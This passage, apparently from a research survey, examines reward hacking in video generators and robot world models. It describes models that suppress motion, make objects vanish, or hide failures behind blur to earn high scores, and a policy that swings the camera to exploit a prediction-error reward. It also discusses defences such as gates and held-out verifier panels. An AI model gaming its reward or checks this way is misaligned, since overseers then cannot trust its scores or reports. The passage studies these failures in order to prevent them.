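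Even the less demanding result would be hard to reproduce with human judges, because the judge was a program that measured each prediction's distance from the true next state. Anyone with that information could train on the true state directly. Human judges would make mistakes and miss small errors, although they do notice errors such as an object passing through a wall. A trained judge such as WorldPhyReward would be cheaper than human judges but would add its own errors. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured only prediction errors and ensemble disagreement, not whether a planner exploits the repaired model less.

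### When the score becomes the target

The main objection to all these uses is that a score can stop measuring plausibility once it becomes an optimization target. Physical residuals are especially vulnerable to this because a rollout in which nothing moves, such as the spring model Frozen's, can have a residual of zero.

Video generators show the same tendency. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) trains a generator with a reward for constant acceleration, which a motionless object also satisfies. The paper describes reward hacking in which objects vanish, minimizing motion, and reports that physics-based constraints reduce it. *PhyMotion* (2026) rewards realistic human movement. Training mostly improved the actions, but in isolated cases the generator suppressed motion or simplified a difficult action. According to the survey *Video Generation Models* (2026), current rewards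 generally favor sharp, stable videos with little motion and often miss sliding or interpenetration.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, trained generators of robot videos with two general-purpose reward models, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex, and found little improvement in the videos. Some videos earned high scores although the robot failed its task. In these videos, blur or shadows hid the defects, the robot barely moved, the background became simpler, or the requested result came about by physically impossible means. One video scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality although the view was blocked.

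In a separate test, both reward models gave a positive score to all 60 clips in which the robot failed or the outcome was not visible. This is weak evidence against the models, because a continuous quality score is almost never exactly zero, so nearly any video would get a positive one. A more informative measure would be how often a failed clip scored higher than a successful one.

Li and colleagues propose an evaluator that first describes the video without seeing the instruction, then compares the description with the task's requirements. It rates task completion $T$, physical plausibility $P$ and visual quality $V$ between 0 and 1 and combines them:

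$$R = (0.70\,T + 0.20\,P + 0.10\,V)(0.5 + 0.5\,P).$$

Under this formula, a robot that fails completely but moves plausibly in a clear video still earns 0.3. Li and colleagues therefore added a gate that sets the reward to zero when the video shows a failure or hides the outcome. The gate cut the number of wrongly rewarded clips from 48 of 60 to none, without zeroing the reward for any of the 20 clips that showed progress.

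That result is probably too high, because the researchers had used 80 such clips while revising the evaluator. They acknowledge that these clips do not establish how well it works on new ones. The reference labels are also automatic, not human. The better reward did bring a small improvement when three generators trained with the full evaluator, raising their scores on questions about robot tasks by 0.8 to 3.1 points out of 100.

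*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers, meaning any person, rule or model that scores a robot's behavior. Verifiers that are quick to consult and need few resources tend to provide less information about whether the task succeeded. Human judgments are the closest to the intended task but require the most resources. A model's own uncertainty requires almost no resources to obtain but describes the model, so a failure that looks familiar can receive a good score. Rules, including physical residuals, need few resources once the state is known, but they are reliable only where the measurements and physical assumptions hold.

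Wan and colleagues also distinguish selecting with a score from optimizing it. They consider average accuracy sufficient for selection, because the candidates were generated without using the score. A training reward must have no exploitable region, because training pushes the model toward any that exists. But the distinction is a matter of degree. On average, the best of 16 videos lies at the 94th percentile of the score, which is mild selection, while the best of 1,000 lies at the 99.9th, where rare errors can dominate, as the earlier example of familiar and unfamiliar plans showed.

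Researchers still know little about how much optimization a robot verifier can withstand. Wan and colleagues found controlled measurements of this for language models but no shared benchmark for robots.

### Independent, held-out and real-world checks

One reply to the objection is to combine checks that fail in different ways. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) trains its video model with six separate reward models. One of them scores the amount of motion, so a frozen video that looks physically plausible still loses points. If the six scores are averaged, high scores on five can outweigh a failure on the sixth. Requiring a minimum on each, as Li and colleagues do with task failure, prevents this. The checks must also be independent, because several judges built on similar vision-language models may all miss the same interpenetration.

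Another reply is to keep some checks out of training altogether. Wan and colleagues propose scoring the first and last versions of a policy with both the verifier it trained on and a panel of verifiers it never encountered. The ratio

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{training}}}$$

compares the two improvements. If the training score rises from 0.60 to 0.80 and the panel's from 0.55 to 0.60, the panel confirms only a quarter of the gain. A negative ratio means that the policy got worse by the panel's standards while its training score improved. This assumes that both scores use comparable scales.

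An energy or momentum residual would suit such a panel because it doesn't share a learned judge's training data. The panel loses its value once engineers use it to choose which version to keep, since that is selection again. It can also make a false gain look real if it misses the same errors as the training verifier.

Real observations provide the strongest test because they do not depend on another model's assessment. *Aligning Physical Reasoning and Video Generation via Coupled Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a generated video for matching the real continuation of the same scene, both in where motion occurs and in how points move relative to one another. A motionless video would score poorly whenever the real scene moves. However, a different but equally possible continuation also gets a lower score.

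*PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) compares a video model's predictions of Minecraft with what happens in the game after the same actions. It trains a policy to play in ways that the model predicts badly, then trains the model on a mixture of these failures and ordinary recordings. The model improved more than one given the same amount of additional training on trajectories from an ordinary policy.

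The policy exploited even this score. With only a weak penalty for departing from normal play, it swung the camera at roughly twice the speed seen in the stable runs. Those frames are hard to predict, but they teach the model little about how the game responds to useful actions. A stronger penalty suppressed the behavior.
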